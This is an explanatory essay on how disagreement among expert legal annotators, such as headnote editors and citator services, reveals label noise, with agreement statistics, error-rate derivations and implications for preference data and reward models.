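# What Disagreement Among Expert Legal Annotators Reveals About Label Noise in Preference Data

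## Holdings, headnotes and preference labels

Developers often train AI models on people's judgments of what makes a good answer. An annotator reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one, and developers collect many thousands of these marks. Some marks will be wrong. Machine-learning researchers call these errors label noise, and they matter because training gives a wrong mark the same weight as a right one. Almost anyone can annotate everyday questions, but questions of law or medicine require experts. Experts' marks can also be wrong, though it is tempting to take them as the truth.

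One expert's marks are not enough to check that assumption. Since the nineteenth century, American legal publishers have paid lawyers to read court decisions, summarise the points of law in them and sort those points by subject. They also record how later courts have treated each decision. Rival publishers do this work on the same decisions, so a researcher can compare their labels.

### Holdings and dicta

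Courts in the United States follow precedent, so a court must generally apply the law laid down by the courts above it. The binding part of an earlier opinion is its holding, the legal proposition that the court decided and needed for its judgment. A statement of law that was not needed for the judgment is a dictum (plural dicta), which later courts may treat as advice or disregard.

In an invented case, *Dunn v. Orchard Court*, a tenant writes to the landlord that a step on the shared staircase is loose, and the landlord does nothing for three weeks. A courier falls on the step, breaks a wrist, sues and wins. The appeal judges uphold the award because the landlord had received the letter and did not fix the step. They reject the courier's further argument that landlords must inspect their stairs every week whether or not anyone complains. They also remark in passing that a landlord might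 owe less care to a burglar.

There was no burglar, so that remark is a dictum on any view. The ruling about the letter is the holding, but it has no fixed wording. A lawyer who acts for landlords would say narrowly that a landlord who receives written notice of a loose step on a shared staircase, and leaves it for three weeks, is liable to a visitor who falls on it. A lawyer who acts for injured people would say broadly that a landlord who knows of a danger in a shared part of a building must take reasonable care to protect anyone lawfully there. Both statements fit the facts and explain the judgment, but they give different results if a guest slips in the car park on ice that the landlord had seen from a window. *Dunn* governs the guest's claim under the broad statement but not under the narrow one, since there was no letter and no staircase. The legal scholar Andrew Michaels, whom the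 *Legal Writing Manual 4th Edition* quotes, treats this as a matter of degree, with a statement coming nearer to a binding holding the more closely it keeps to the facts.

Whether the ruling on weekly inspections is a holding depends on which definition a court uses. Most courts would call it a dictum, because the courier won without it and so it was not necessary to the judgment. But Tyler (2020), in *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent*, notes that several state courts and one federal court of appeals count any ruling that expressly resolves an issue in the case as a holding. Under that definition, the inspection ruling is binding. Abramowicz and Stearns (2005), in *Defining Dicta*, propose a third test, under which a holding must be actually decided, rest on the facts of the case and lead to the judgment. The inspection ruling fails this test because it supported the side that lost.

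Judges could spare their readers much of this by marking their holdings. Abramowicz and Stearns observe that judges sometimes do so precisely, but more often characterise their holdings loosely or not at all. Blackman (2013), in *Much Ado About Dictum*, drew on more than four hundred cases in which courts drew the line between holding and dictum, and concluded that applying either label is "an entirely subjective process". That is probably too strong, because cases in which a court draws the line are likely to be ones where its position was in doubt. Abramowicz and Stearns also grant that judges and scholars share intuitions that often lead them to the same answer, but find no common basis for drawing the line in even modestly complex cases.

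Later litigation does not reliably settle whether a statement is holding or dictum, so many doubtful statements never receive an authoritative label that an annotator could use. Klein and Devins (2013) found that lawyers frequently cite the distinction in their briefs but have little reason to expect a lower court to use it to reject a higher court's dicta. Pierre Leval, a federal appeals judge, objected to such deference in *Judging Under the Constitution* (2006), arguing that a court that accepts an earlier dictum as binding law fails in its own duty to decide the question.

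### What publishers' editors do

Most American lawyers encounter a court decision through material that a publisher has added to it. The oldest of these additions is the headnote, a short summary of one point of law, which the publisher prints above the opinion. Thomson Reuters, which owns West Publishing and its database Westlaw, has about 1,500 attorney-editors who write more than 490,000 headnotes a year, according to *Caselaw taxonomy and the evolution of the legal system* (Elstad, 2022).

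West's instructions to these editors became public through a copyright suit, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, and Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) describes them in an opinion for a federal appeals court. An editor should convey the most important points of an opinion, include only the essential facts and keep each headnote to 800 characters where possible. The headnote may state the law in the abstract or the result the law compels on the facts. An editor has to make that choice for every headnote, and it is similar to the choice between the broad and narrow readings of *Dunn*.

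A headnote is therefore not the same as a holding. The inspection ruling in *Dunn* is important by most standards, and a West editor could well write a headnote for it, although most courts would call it a dictum. LexisNexis, West's main competitor, uses a standard closer to the legal concept of a holding. According to its *Case Law & Shepard's Editorial Process* (2013), LexisNexis editors pick out the points of law that are "material to the resolution of the case", though they still have to judge which points were material.

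West's editors write their own headnotes, while LexisNexis' *Caselaw Summaries and Headnotes* (2008) describes the company's headnotes as drawn directly from the court's language. For *Dunn*, a Lexis editor would copy the sentence in which the judges stated the landlord's duty. A West editor might write a new sentence that combines the letter, the step and the three weeks from different paragraphs. Michigan Bar Journal's *Headnotes* (2003) found the Lexis versions nearly verbatim, with occasional small changes, while each West headnote was a single sentence, even if it ran to 250 words.

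A Lexis editor mainly chooses which passages to take, while a West editor chooses the points and often the words as well. This difference is easy to overstate, because West's guidelines tell editors generally to follow the court's language, departing from it so that a headnote makes sense to someone who has not read the opinion. In the copyright suit, six legal research platforms argued that headnotes are almost wholly unoriginal and that many simply copy the opinion, as Stanford Law School's *Juelsgaard Clinic Urges Court to Protect Innovation in Legal Search* (2025) reports. The appeals court disagreed in September 2026 and found enough creativity for copyright. But copyright requires very little creativity, so the ruling doesn't show how much two editors' wordings would usually differ.

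West then files each headnote under one or more Key Numbers, the entries of a subject index that began in the nineteenth century with seven broad categories. The index has since grown to more than 400 topics and nearly 100,000 separate points of law, according to Thomson Reuters' *Efficient legal research*. A headnote from *Dunn* might go under landlord and tenant, negligence, or both. Hall's *The Westlaw editorial process for case law* reports that around 2012 the classification team added about 2,300 Key Numbers to 250 cases on a typical day, or roughly nine per case. A lawyer who searches by Key Number relies on all these decisions. Colorado Lawyer's *Westlaw's Key Number System* (2022) notes that the system rests on the editors' interpretation of an opinion, not on the opinion itself.

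LexisNexis also has a topic system, but accounts of who assigns the topics conflict. A company account manager told the law library blog Hunter's Query that an editor chooses every topic by hand and other editors check it, without using computers. Mart (2013), in *The Case for Curation*, reports that LexisNexis classified its existing cases, from 1999 onwards, mainly with algorithms. *KeySearch, West's Key Number System, and Lexis' Search Advisor*, a 2001 review by Curling, a librarian, also describes an automated system with editors maintaining the topics. The account manager may have been describing later practice. Either way, some Lexis topic labels are not expert judgments, so comparing the two publishers' labels may sometimes mean comparing a lawyer's choice with a program's output.

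The last addition is the citator, a service that records how later decisions treated an earlier one. Examples are Shepard's (LexisNexis), KeyCite (Thomson Reuters) and BCite (Bloomberg Law). If a later court says that *Dunn* concerned staircases and does not apply to ice, the citator would give *Dunn* the treatment label "distinguished". If the state's highest court rejects the rule, the label would be "overruled", and a lawyer who sees it knows not to rely on the case. At Shepard's, attorney-editors read each new decision for its effect on every authority it cites and attach a phrase from a fixed list, and the company audits samples of their work. Kirschenfeld (2016) studied whether readers understand these phrases as the editors meant them, and came away with serious doubts about the citator's place in legal research.

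### From editors' labels to preference pairs

AI systems already train on editors' judgments. The copyright suit arose because ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, wanted a search engine that would answer plain-language legal questions with passages from opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for it, each with one legal question and four to six passages. The drafters marked every passage as great, good, topical or irrelevant, and each memo had to contain at least one of each. They used thousands of West headnotes to frame the questions. Montgomery-Reeves records that the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote, so a West editor's choice became the right answer in the training data. Thomson Reuters has also trained its own search function on headnotes. Its chief executive told Ambrogi (2026), in *Thomson Reuters CEO Steve Hasker on the Next Generation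 of CoCounsel*, that the expertise of 2,700 attorney-editors went into training the company's AI agent.

ROSS used graded labels. The makers of today's language models rely heavily on a simpler kind, the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label marking the better response. (A ROSS memo implies at least six such pairs, since a great passage beats a good one, a good one beats a topical one, and so on.) Suppose the prompt asks for a one-sentence summary of the holding in *Dunn*, and one response gives the narrow version while the other gives the broad one. A lawyer prefers the narrow one, and the dataset stores that choice, often without the reason. The lawyer may have thought the broad version overstated what the court decided, or may have been influenced by a career spent defending landlords. A colleague might have chosen the broad version, but a dataset with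 one label per pair wouldn't record that disagreement. Other pairs are much easier. If one summary wrongly said that the landlord won, any lawyer who preferred it would withdraw the label on a second look.

Paying lawyers to judge every response a model writes during training would be too expensive, so developers train a substitute, the reward model. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Training on the preference pairs adjusts the reward model until it tends to score the preferred response higher, using a formula (usually the Bradley-Terry model) that turns the gap between two scores into a probability that one response is preferred to the other. Developers then train a second model, which will write summaries for customers, by having the reward model score its responses and making high-scoring kinds of response more likely. If the lawyers' labels favoured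 narrow summaries, the finished system will tend to write narrow summaries, even for cases that none of those lawyers read.

All this assumes that the lawyer can tell which response is better. Scalable oversight refers to methods for helping people supervise AI work they could not reliably judge unaided. In one method, a second model criticises the first model's answer, and in another, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. To test whether a method works, researchers commonly compare its verdicts with answers they already trust, which in specialist fields tend to come from experts.

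### The argument and why law can test it

If experts are unreliable, then, the damage could reach both the training of a model and the checks on it. The argument for that conclusion has four premises:

1. Trained experts often disagree about how to label the same material.
2. Their disagreement shows that there is error in the labels.
3. Preference labels inherit that error.
4. Reward models and oversight methods that depend on such labels are limited as a result.

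Each step needs its own evidence. If one lawyer summarises *Dunn* broadly and another summarises it narrowly, they disagree, but neither has made a mistake that careful review would expose. The lawyer who picked the wrong winner has. An agreement rate, the share of items to which two annotators gave the same label, counts both kinds of disagreement alike. It is also uncertain how much of what is true of an editor's work applies to preference labelling. Choosing the better of two finished summaries may be easier than writing one, or than finding the right place among 100,000 Key Numbers. A reward model also learns from many labels at once, so scattered mistakes may partly cancel out, but mistakes that annotators share would not.

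Law is a good field for this test because a lack of training can't explain the annotators' disagreements. According to Elstad, the 1,500 attorney-editors have about 16,000 years of experience in total, an average of more than ten years each. The same decisions are also labelled repeatedly, and few fields have so much duplicate expert labelling that others have already paid for. The Michigan Bar Journal reports that, besides the West and Lexis headnotes, LexisNexis produced two separate sets of case summaries for Michigan law, one for a digest and one for its annotated statutes. This duplication let Mart take matching headnotes from ninety important cases and compare what each publisher's system linked to them.

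The labels also have consequences, which gives the people who make them a reason to take care. A lawyer who misses an "overruled" label may build a client's case on law that is no longer valid. Some law firms left Westlaw for ROSS, and Thomson Reuters sued ROSS for copying its headnotes. The trial court held that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 of them. LexisNexis (2025) advertises a comparison of Shepard's and KeyCite on the same 1,000 cases, in which Shepard's, its own product, provides more analysis.

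Two features of legal work make it harder to generalize to other fields. Lawyers learn to state a precedent broadly or narrowly depending on what the client needs, so they may disagree about a holding more than engineers would about a measurement. West and Lexis also give their editors different instructions, so their labels can differ even when the editors read a case the same way.

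## How agreement is measured and what it implies about error

In an invented example, two editors read the same 100 passages from court opinions and sort each one into holding or dictum:

| | Second editor: holding | Second editor: dictum |
|---|---|---|
| **First editor: holding** | 40 | 10 |
| **First editor: dictum** | 10 | 40 |

Their agreement rate is 0.80, because they gave the same label to 80 of the 100 passages. Some of those matches could be luck. Each editor answered "holding" half the time, so two people who tossed coins instead of reading would also have matched on about 50 passages. Chance-corrected measures take this luck out. The best known is Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960 for research in psychology:

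κ = (A − P) / (1 − P)

Here A is the agreement rate and P is the agreement expected by chance. We find P by multiplying the two editors' frequencies for each label and adding the results: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (2009), put the usual threshold for an acceptable dataset at about 0.67, so these editors' kappa would be slightly too low.

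When one label is rare, kappa can be low despite high agreement, and a single decision can change it a lot. Suppose two citator editors check 100 later decisions to see whether each one overruled an earlier case. They both answer no for 90 decisions. Each editor also marks five decisions as "overruled", but never the same five. The agreement rate is 0.90, higher than before. But each editor answered no 95 times, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.905, and kappa is about −0.05. If both editors had marked one of those ten disputed decisions as "overruled", kappa would have been 0.13. The agreement rate is high because overrulings are rare, but kappa is low because the editors never agreed on one, which matters more to a lawyer who relies on the citator.

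The same problem arises with real legal labels. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators scored a language model's summaries of legal issues from 1 to 5. They gave identical scores between 64.3% and 100% of the time, depending on which quality they were scoring. Most summaries received the same high score, which made kappa unstable, so the study relied on Gwet's AC2, another chance-corrected measure. AC2 never fell below 0.93, but the version used gives most of the credit for a match when two scores are close. It can therefore reach 0.93 even when the annotators gave different scores to more than a third of the items. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a study of simplified legal text, found high raw agreement but weak chance-corrected agreement on how simple the text was. A single agreement figure can mislead unless the reader also knows how common each label was.

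### More annotators and longer passages

Cohen's kappa compares two annotators. Fleiss' kappa extends it to larger groups by counting the pairs of annotators who agree. Five annotators form ten pairs, of which six agree if the group splits four to one on a passage and four agree if it splits three to two. The share of pairs that agree, averaged over all the passages, gives A, and the label frequencies of the whole group give P. The formula is otherwise the same.

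Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the 100 passages, it also comes to 0.60. It is more flexible than the kappas because it allows for missing labels and can count large disagreements on a scale more heavily than small ones. *ANNOTARES* (2026), a dataset of German statutes, used alpha because the number of annotations varied from word to word.

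One version of alpha measures agreement when annotators choose where each passage begins and ends. *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026) applied it character by character to ten cases that two people had annotated independently. Alpha was 0.879 for the background facts, 0.613 for statements of the legal rule and 0.454 for procedural history. These figures combine disagreement about labels with disagreement about boundaries, since annotators who agree that a passage states a rule may still mark different stretches of text.

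*Concepts and Measurement in Empirical Legal Studies in EU Law* (2026) recommends measuring agreement among coders of court decisions with Krippendorff's alpha or Fleiss' kappa rather than simple percentages. However, *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) notes that many studies of legal language processing either use a single annotator or do not report agreement.

### From agreement to error

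All of these statistics measure reliability, which is whether labelling again gives the same label. Using them to draw conclusions about validity, which is whether the label is right, requires assumptions.

Suppose every passage has one right answer, both editors make mistakes at the same rate e, and one editor's mistakes have no connection with the other's. With only two labels to choose from, the editors agree when both are right, with probability (1 − e)², or when both are wrong, with probability e². So:

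A = (1 − e)² + e²

Solving for e gives:

e = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

An agreement rate of 0.80 gives an error rate of about 0.11. (The equation has a second solution, 0.89, but that would mean the editors were usually wrong.) The editors would both be right on about 79 of the 100 passages, both be wrong on about one, and disagree on 20. Nearly every mistake would therefore show up as a disagreement, and if a senior editor settled those 20 correctly, about one wrong label would remain.

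Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues, in *When Annotators Disagree* (2026), derive a similar formula for any number of labels, m:

e = (1 − 1/m) × (1 − √κ)

For two labels and a kappa of 0.60, their formula also gives an error rate of 0.11. It further assumes that all the labels are equally common and that annotators are equally likely to make any of the possible mistakes. It can't be used for the "overruled" labels, because their kappa is negative and so has no real square root. The formula based on the agreement rate can be used there and gives an error rate of 0.05, but that figure can be misleading. If none of the 100 decisions had really overruled anything, each editor would be right 95% of the time but wrong every time they wrote "overruled".

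### When the assumptions fail

Editors who share training and instructions are likely to share mistakes. Suppose the instructions define a holding as any ruling that resolves an issue, but the people using the labels count only rulings that were necessary to the judgment. If 15 of the 80 agreed passages are like the ruling on weekly inspections in *Dunn*, both editors have mislabelled all 15 for those users. Each editor is also wrong on about half of the 20 splits. The true error rate is then about 0.25, but the agreement rate is still 0.80 and the formula gives 0.11.

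Agreement limits how accurate annotators can be if they are positively correlated, meaning that each is at least as likely to be right when another is right. Under this condition, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) prove in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* that the average accuracy of a large group is at most about the square root of its average agreement rate. Agreement of 0.80 would cap accuracy at about 0.89, which corresponds to an error rate of about 0.11. Agreement sets no matching lower limit on accuracy, because annotators who all make the same mistakes agree perfectly, so 0.11 is better read as a minimum error rate than as an estimate.

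How often lawyers make the same mistakes is less clear. Harbison, Grossman and colleagues watched trained, experienced barristers review documents for a major Irish lawsuit and saw several anomalous patterns of behaviour that could have significantly affected the results. They did not blame the reviewers or the conditions of that review. If they are right, other reviewers may well show the same patterns, in which case their errors would not be independent.

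The assumption of equal annotators is easier to do without. When two editors have different error rates, e₁ and e₂, but still err independently, the formula becomes:

(1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂) = 2A − 1

When A is 0.80, the first editor could be perfect and the second wrong 20% of the time, or both could be wrong 11% of the time. Their labels alone are not enough to distinguish these cases, but adding a third editor's labels can help. Suppose the first editor agrees with each of the others at 0.80, while the second and third agree with each other at only 0.68. The three equations have one sensible solution, in which the first editor makes no mistakes and the other two each have an error rate of 0.20. Bucarelli and colleagues extend this approach to more labels but warn that the estimates become less stable. The approach still assumes that the editors' errors are independent, so if the second and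 third editors had trained together and shared mistakes, the calculation would overestimate their accuracy.

Passages also differ in difficulty. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman model an extreme case in which annotators always agree on easy items and toss coins on hard ones. When the labels are equally common, kappa then estimates the share of easy items, so a kappa of 0.60 would mean 60 easy passages and 40 hard ones out of 100. The editors would split on about 20 of the hard passages and match by luck on the other 20, so a quarter of their 80 agreed labels would be coin tosses. These counts are consistent with different amounts of label error. If each hard passage has a right answer, the true error rate is 0.20. If the hard passages are more like the choice between the broad and narrow statements of *Dunn*, where lawyers can defend either answer, there may be no label error.

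Beigman Klebanov and Beigman accept that the coin tossing is a simplification, but it has some basis. When they asked annotators of metaphors to review their own work after four to eight weeks, some withdrew marks they had made. The model also gives a reason not to judge a dataset by its overall kappa. With 1,000 items, two annotators and a kappa of 0.80, as many as 13.8% of the agreed labels could be due to luck, at 95% confidence. With five annotators who are unanimous on 660 of the 1,000 items, the most likely kappa is only about 0.64, but no more than 5% of the unanimous labels would be due to luck. A dataset with mediocre overall agreement can therefore contain a large subset of fairly clean labels. For legal data, that subset might leave out the questions for which people need an expert.

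In an extreme case from *JUDGEBERT*, annotators judging whether a simplified text kept the legal meaning of the original agreed only 26% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10. The study did not treat this as a problem, on the grounds that legal meaning depends on the individual lawyer's interpretation. That may be right, but the agreement figures can't show it, because careless annotators could have produced equally low agreement.

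### Does agreement limit how good a model can be?

Researchers often treat agreement between people as a ceiling on model performance. They reason that if two lawyers agree on only 80% of passages, no program can do better than 80%.

The error formula shows that a model can agree with an editor more often than the editors agree with each other. A model that always gave the right answer would agree with an editor whenever that editor was right, which is 1 − e of the time, or 89%. A mistake by either editor, however, can make the two disagree. The difference between the two agreement rates is e(1 − 2e), which is positive whenever the editors make some mistakes but are right more often than wrong.

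Boguslav and Cohen, in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), tested the assumption that annotator agreement limits how well a machine can perform, though in biomedical language processing, not law. They and a professional search service looked separately for the origin of the claim and found six papers that stated it explicitly, none of which cited a source. The search service then looked for counterexamples, starting with about 100 papers, and found six papers describing 20 systems that scored higher than annotator agreement. One of these systems detected lies in data from real trials, a task on which people do only slightly better than chance. Across the 20 systems, the median agreement was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.836.

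These counterexamples refute a strict ceiling, but they don't show how often models exceed annotator agreement, because the search selected papers in which this had happened. Boguslav and Cohen also argue that the results are not just noise, because systems scored higher on tasks where annotators agreed more. That is weak evidence, since easy tasks would raise both system scores and annotator agreement.

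Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two annotators who labelled items with some randomness, and trained a simple model on 1,000 of their labels. Over 100 runs, the annotators' kappa with each other averaged 0.16, while the model's kappa with them was about 0.35. Richie and colleagues then made the annotators more consistent, gave them different thresholds for the same label, hid from the model a factor that the annotators used, and added randomness to the model's answers. In 46 of 54 combinations of these conditions, the model still agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other. The exceptions were mainly cases where the model's answers were random and it lacked information that the annotators had.

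The model's lead grew when annotators used different thresholds, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than they were to each other. A model trained on legal labels from one editor who reads holdings broadly and another who reads them narrowly might agree with both fairly often, but follow a standard that neither would defend.

An editor's errors limit a model's measured score, but not how accurate the model can be. A perfect model would score only 0.89 against an editor with an error rate of 0.11, and any model that scores higher must be matching some of the editor's mistakes. Roegiest and McNulty (2019), in *Variations in Assessor Agreement in Due Diligence*, found signs that models learn the habits of the person whose labels they are trained on. Nine lawyers searched 50 contracts for passages on five topics, and the researchers trained separate models on each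 lawyer's choices. The models agreed with one another about as much as the lawyers had, so they had picked up at least some of the differences between the lawyers.

This affects attempts to show that a model is better than its annotators. Xu and colleagues propose comparing the model's match with the annotators' majority label against the cap on the annotators' accuracy. If annotators agree at 0.80, the cap is about 0.89, so a model that matched the majority on 92% of a large enough sample would count as more accurate than the average annotator. By this test, they found that some models were already better than people at judging the sentiment of a text and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. But the test assumes that when the majority label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right label than to repeat the mistake. A model that has learned its annotators' shared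 mistakes would violate this assumption and could pass the test by repeating them. The same caution applies to legal comparisons of models with coder agreement, such as the Lawma study of court opinions.

### Consistency among contract reviewers

In *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers*, Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2024) at the legal software company Onit used senior lawyers' labels to grade other reviewers. The senior lawyers decided whether each of ten procurement contracts met each standard on a checklist, and their majority view became the answer key. Junior lawyers, outsourced reviewers and several language models from 2023 then did the same task.

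The study measured agreement with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic designed to check whether the questions in a test measure the same thing. For k reviewers:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − the sum of the reviewers' variances / the variance of their combined scores)

A high alpha means that the reviewers' scores rise and fall together, but the scores need not match. If one reviewer rates the risk in three clauses as 1, 2 and 3, and another rates them 3, 4 and 5, they never agree, yet alpha is 1, its maximum.

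Alpha was 0.923 for all the reviewers together, 0.765 for the junior lawyers and 0.719 for the senior lawyers. Martin and colleagues took the overall figure as a sign of very strong consensus. But alpha tends to rise as reviewers are added, even when any two of them agree no more than before. This may partly explain why the combined figure is higher than that of either group of lawyers.

The senior lawyers' 0.719 therefore does not mean that they agreed 72% of the time. If their yes and no answers were about equally common, it would correspond to an average agreement rate of 73% for three lawyers but only 67% for five. If their errors were also independent, each senior lawyer would be wrong about 16% of the time in a group of three and 21% in a group of five, while the majority view would be wrong about 7% of the time in either case. If the senior lawyers shared mistakes, the key would contain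 more errors than that.

The outsourced reviewers had an alpha of 1, which for yes-or-no answers means they gave identical labels. The error formula would give them an error rate of zero, but they missed about 18% of the issues in the contracts when judged by the senior lawyers' key. Either they all missed the same issues or the key was wrong about some of them, and we can't tell which from their agreement.

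The outsourced reviewers had an F1 score of 0.874 for finding issues, the best language model 0.871 and the junior lawyers 0.860. F1 combines the share of reported issues that were real with the share of real issues that were reported. The gaps are too small to rank the three, because there were only ten contracts and 7% of the answers in the key could be wrong.

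## How consistently publishers' editors classify precedents

In a 2018 article, Paul Hellyer, a librarian at William & Mary Law School, compared three citators, Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite. According to a review in Jotwell, he believed it was the largest statistical comparison of its kind. He started from 73 decisions that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, published in January 1984. He then collected the 357 citations of those decisions that at least one citator had marked as negative, meaning that the later court had overruled, criticised, distinguished or otherwise weakened the earlier decision. Hellyer read the later opinions and judged for himself how each had treated the earlier case.

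All three citators marked the treatment as negative in only 53 of the 357 citations. In the other 304, or 85%, at least one recorded no negative treatment. When all three did mark it, their labels usually agreed in substance (40 of 53). Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026) quotes Hellyer's own summary, which puts three-way agreement at 11% by dividing those 40 by all 357 citations. Although Filevine sells a rival citator and has an interest in the comparison, the figures come from Hellyer.

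Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) reports that, measured against Hellyer's reading, Shepard's failed on 33% of citations, KeyCite on 38% and BCite on 72%. A citator failed if it omitted the later decision, recorded it as neutral or positive, or marked it as negative with the wrong description. The omitted decisions were unpublished ones, which may matter less to lawyers. Hellyer concluded that the citators' main weakness was their editors' analysis of what a later court had done, and that they had less trouble finding the decisions.

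Some of these mistakes concerned overruling, the label that matters most. The Supreme Court overruled four of the cases in Hellyer's data. Each citator mislabelled at least one of these overrulings, and one mislabelled three, though four cases are too few to rank the citators. Hellyer also found that such a mistake can lead to others. For example, an editor with no record that a higher court overruled *Dunn* could read a later judge's remark that *Dunn* is no longer good law as mere criticism.

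Hellyer showed his results to the three vendors before publication, and the article describes and answers some of their criticisms. The failure rates are open to the objection that they depend on his own opinion of each citation, but he replied that, regardless of his judgment, the citators contradict one another on almost 90% of the negative labels he reviewed. If nobody can resolve those conflicts objectively, he argued, the labels are "nothing more than idiosyncratic opinion" and lawyers shouldn't rely on them. None of the three citators had marked any citation as ambiguous.

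This is a good answer to companies that advertise their citators as reliable. It is weaker as evidence of label error, because it leaves out the possibility that two different labels are both acceptable. Hellyer's own annotations allow for that possibility.

### What the 85% measures

Hellyer's sample contains only citations that at least one citator had flagged. An ordinary agreement rate would also count the citations that all three left unflagged, which were probably far more numerous. If later courts had cited the 73 decisions 3,570 times, or about 49 times each, the three citators would have agreed that 3,213 citations were not negative and that 53 were. That is agreement on 91% of all citations, with the same labels that produce 85% disagreement in Hellyer's sample.

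That 91% overstates the editors' consistency because negative treatment is rare, so Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is a better guide. The 3,570 citations give 10,710 pairs of labels. Each disputed citation has two conflicting pairs, for a total of 608, so the average agreement rate is 94%. Kappa ranges from 0.31 if every disputed citation had one flag to 0.57 if every one had two.

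The invented total makes little difference. With ten times as many citations, kappa would lie between 0.34 and 0.60. Both this range and the earlier one are below the 0.67 that researchers often require of a dataset. Hellyer's way of choosing citations therefore makes the disagreement look much worse than an ordinary agreement rate would. But a fairer measure still shows only moderate agreement on whether a treatment was negative.

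BCite accounts for much of the disagreement. If Shepard's was right on about 67% of the citations, KeyCite on about 62% and BCite on about 28%, and they failed independently, all three would be right on about 12% of them (0.67 × 0.62 × 0.28). The three citators agreed on the kind of treatment in 11%. Without BCite, the same calculation has the other two both right on about 42%. This is only a rough check, since citators can also agree on a wrong label.

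The closeness of 12% and 11% suggests that the companies' mistakes were largely independent, as the error formulas in the previous section assume. But Hellyer's sample could not include citations that all three citators had failed to flag. If their editors tend to overlook the same kinds of negative treatment, those shared mistakes are missing from his figures and the true failure rates are higher.

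Some of the disagreement comes from differences in coverage and company policy rather than from how editors read opinions. A citator that doesn't cover an unpublished decision can't label it, and companies have different policies on what deserves a flag. In the LexisNexis (2026) comparison of 1,000 cases, Shepard's put a signal on 98.7% of them, while KeyCite left 77.3% without any flag. But the two identified cases that were no longer good law at similar rates, a result LexisNexis had little reason to invent because KeyCite is a rival product. Shepard's also uses its signals for positive treatment and for significant analysis by a later court, so the large gap mostly reflects different choices about what to show.

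A recent test by John Rizner, a Filevine employee, shows how an overlap figure can obscure this kind of difference. Rizner looked up negative treatment of one case, *Freedom Mortgage Corp. v. Engel*, in reported opinions. Legal Tech Monitor reports that he found 28 decisions on Westlaw and 13 on Lexis, with an overlap of about 41%. That percentage fits 12 shared decisions out of 29 different ones. If so, Westlaw listed all but one of the decisions on Lexis and 16 more, and the low overlap would come almost entirely from Westlaw's longer list rather than from disagreement about the decisions Lexis listed. One case can't show whether this is typical.

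### Why Shepard's can still be reliable

Political scientists, who use Shepard's labels as data on how courts treat precedent, have rated them more favorably. In *Measuring legal change*, Spriggs and Hansford (2000) tested the labels and found them "quite reliable", though reliability varied notably between treatment categories. They also warned that several features of Shepard's could affect the validity of measures based on it, but concluded that it can be a highly appropriate data source for scholars who keep those features in mind.

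This finding is compatible with Hellyer's. Spriggs and Hansford examined one service with one set of rules, while his 85% comes from comparing three services, including the much weaker BCite. His 33% failure rate for Shepard's alone is a closer comparison, but it covers only citations that at least one citator had marked as negative. Shepard's also labels positive treatment, so it can be right about most of its labels and still make many mistakes on a smaller group of difficult ones.

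Hellyer also measured validity, not reliability. A company whose policy is to omit certain unpublished decisions can have reliable labels, even though Hellyer would count each omission as a failure.

Spriggs and Hansford explain in *The U.S. Supreme Court's Incorporation and Interpretation of Precedent* that Shepard's treats a precedent as interpreted only if the later opinion contains specific language interpreting it. This rule probably helps Shepard's editors to be consistent, because two editors are more likely to agree on whether certain words are present than on what a judge was implying. But it also excludes cases in which a court abandons an earlier legal rule without saying so. If the state's highest court decided a case about an icy car park in a way that contradicted *Dunn* without mentioning it, Shepard's would record no treatment.

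The opinions may have been easier to label too. That later study covered how Supreme Court majority opinions in 182 cases treated the Court's own precedents. Justices have good reason to be explicit when they limit or reject a precedent, because lower courts must follow what they write. Hellyer's citations all concerned decisions of a single appeals court, and some came from unpublished opinions, where a judge may say much less about an earlier case.

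Even so, Spriggs and Hansford did not rely on Shepard's alone to identify overruled cases, the most serious label. For *Explaining the Overruling of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent* (2002), they relied mainly on a list that two other scholars had compiled, and used Shepard's as one of several sources to update it. The final list had only 97 overruled precedents among 5,971 cases, so a handful of wrong labels could have changed their results. Their use of other sources fits with the mistakes Hellyer found on overrulings, though it may simply have been good practice.

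### Wrong labels and acceptable alternatives

Hellyer's annotations allow an estimate of how much of the disagreement was a matter of opinion. He shared them with Demir and Canbaz, who turned them into a test for language models in *Validate Your Authority* (2026). They first removed the citations he had marked as ambiguous, meaning that reasonable legal experts might disagree about the treatment. This left 329 of the 357 citations, which implies that he had marked only 28, or 8%, as ambiguous.

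A second group of citations had more than one acceptable label. For example, Hellyer might accept both "criticized by" and "questioned by". Demir and Canbaz could obtain the full text of the later opinion for 239 of the 329 citations, and 46 of those (19%) were in this group.

The three citators did not all agree on the kind of treatment in 317 citations. If 19% of the 329 unambiguous citations had more than one acceptable label, that would be about 63 citations, or 91 with the 28 ambiguous ones. Even if the citators disagreed on all 91, legitimate disagreement would explain at most about 29% of the 317. In the rest, by Hellyer's reading, at least one citator had omitted the decision or labeled it wrongly.

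Most of those failures were probably missed negative treatments. Citators can also disagree because one of them wrongly flags a neutral citation, but only ten of the 239 citations turned out to be neutral. An unflagged citation looks like a neutral one, so a model trained on a citator's labels would learn that some negative treatments are harmless.

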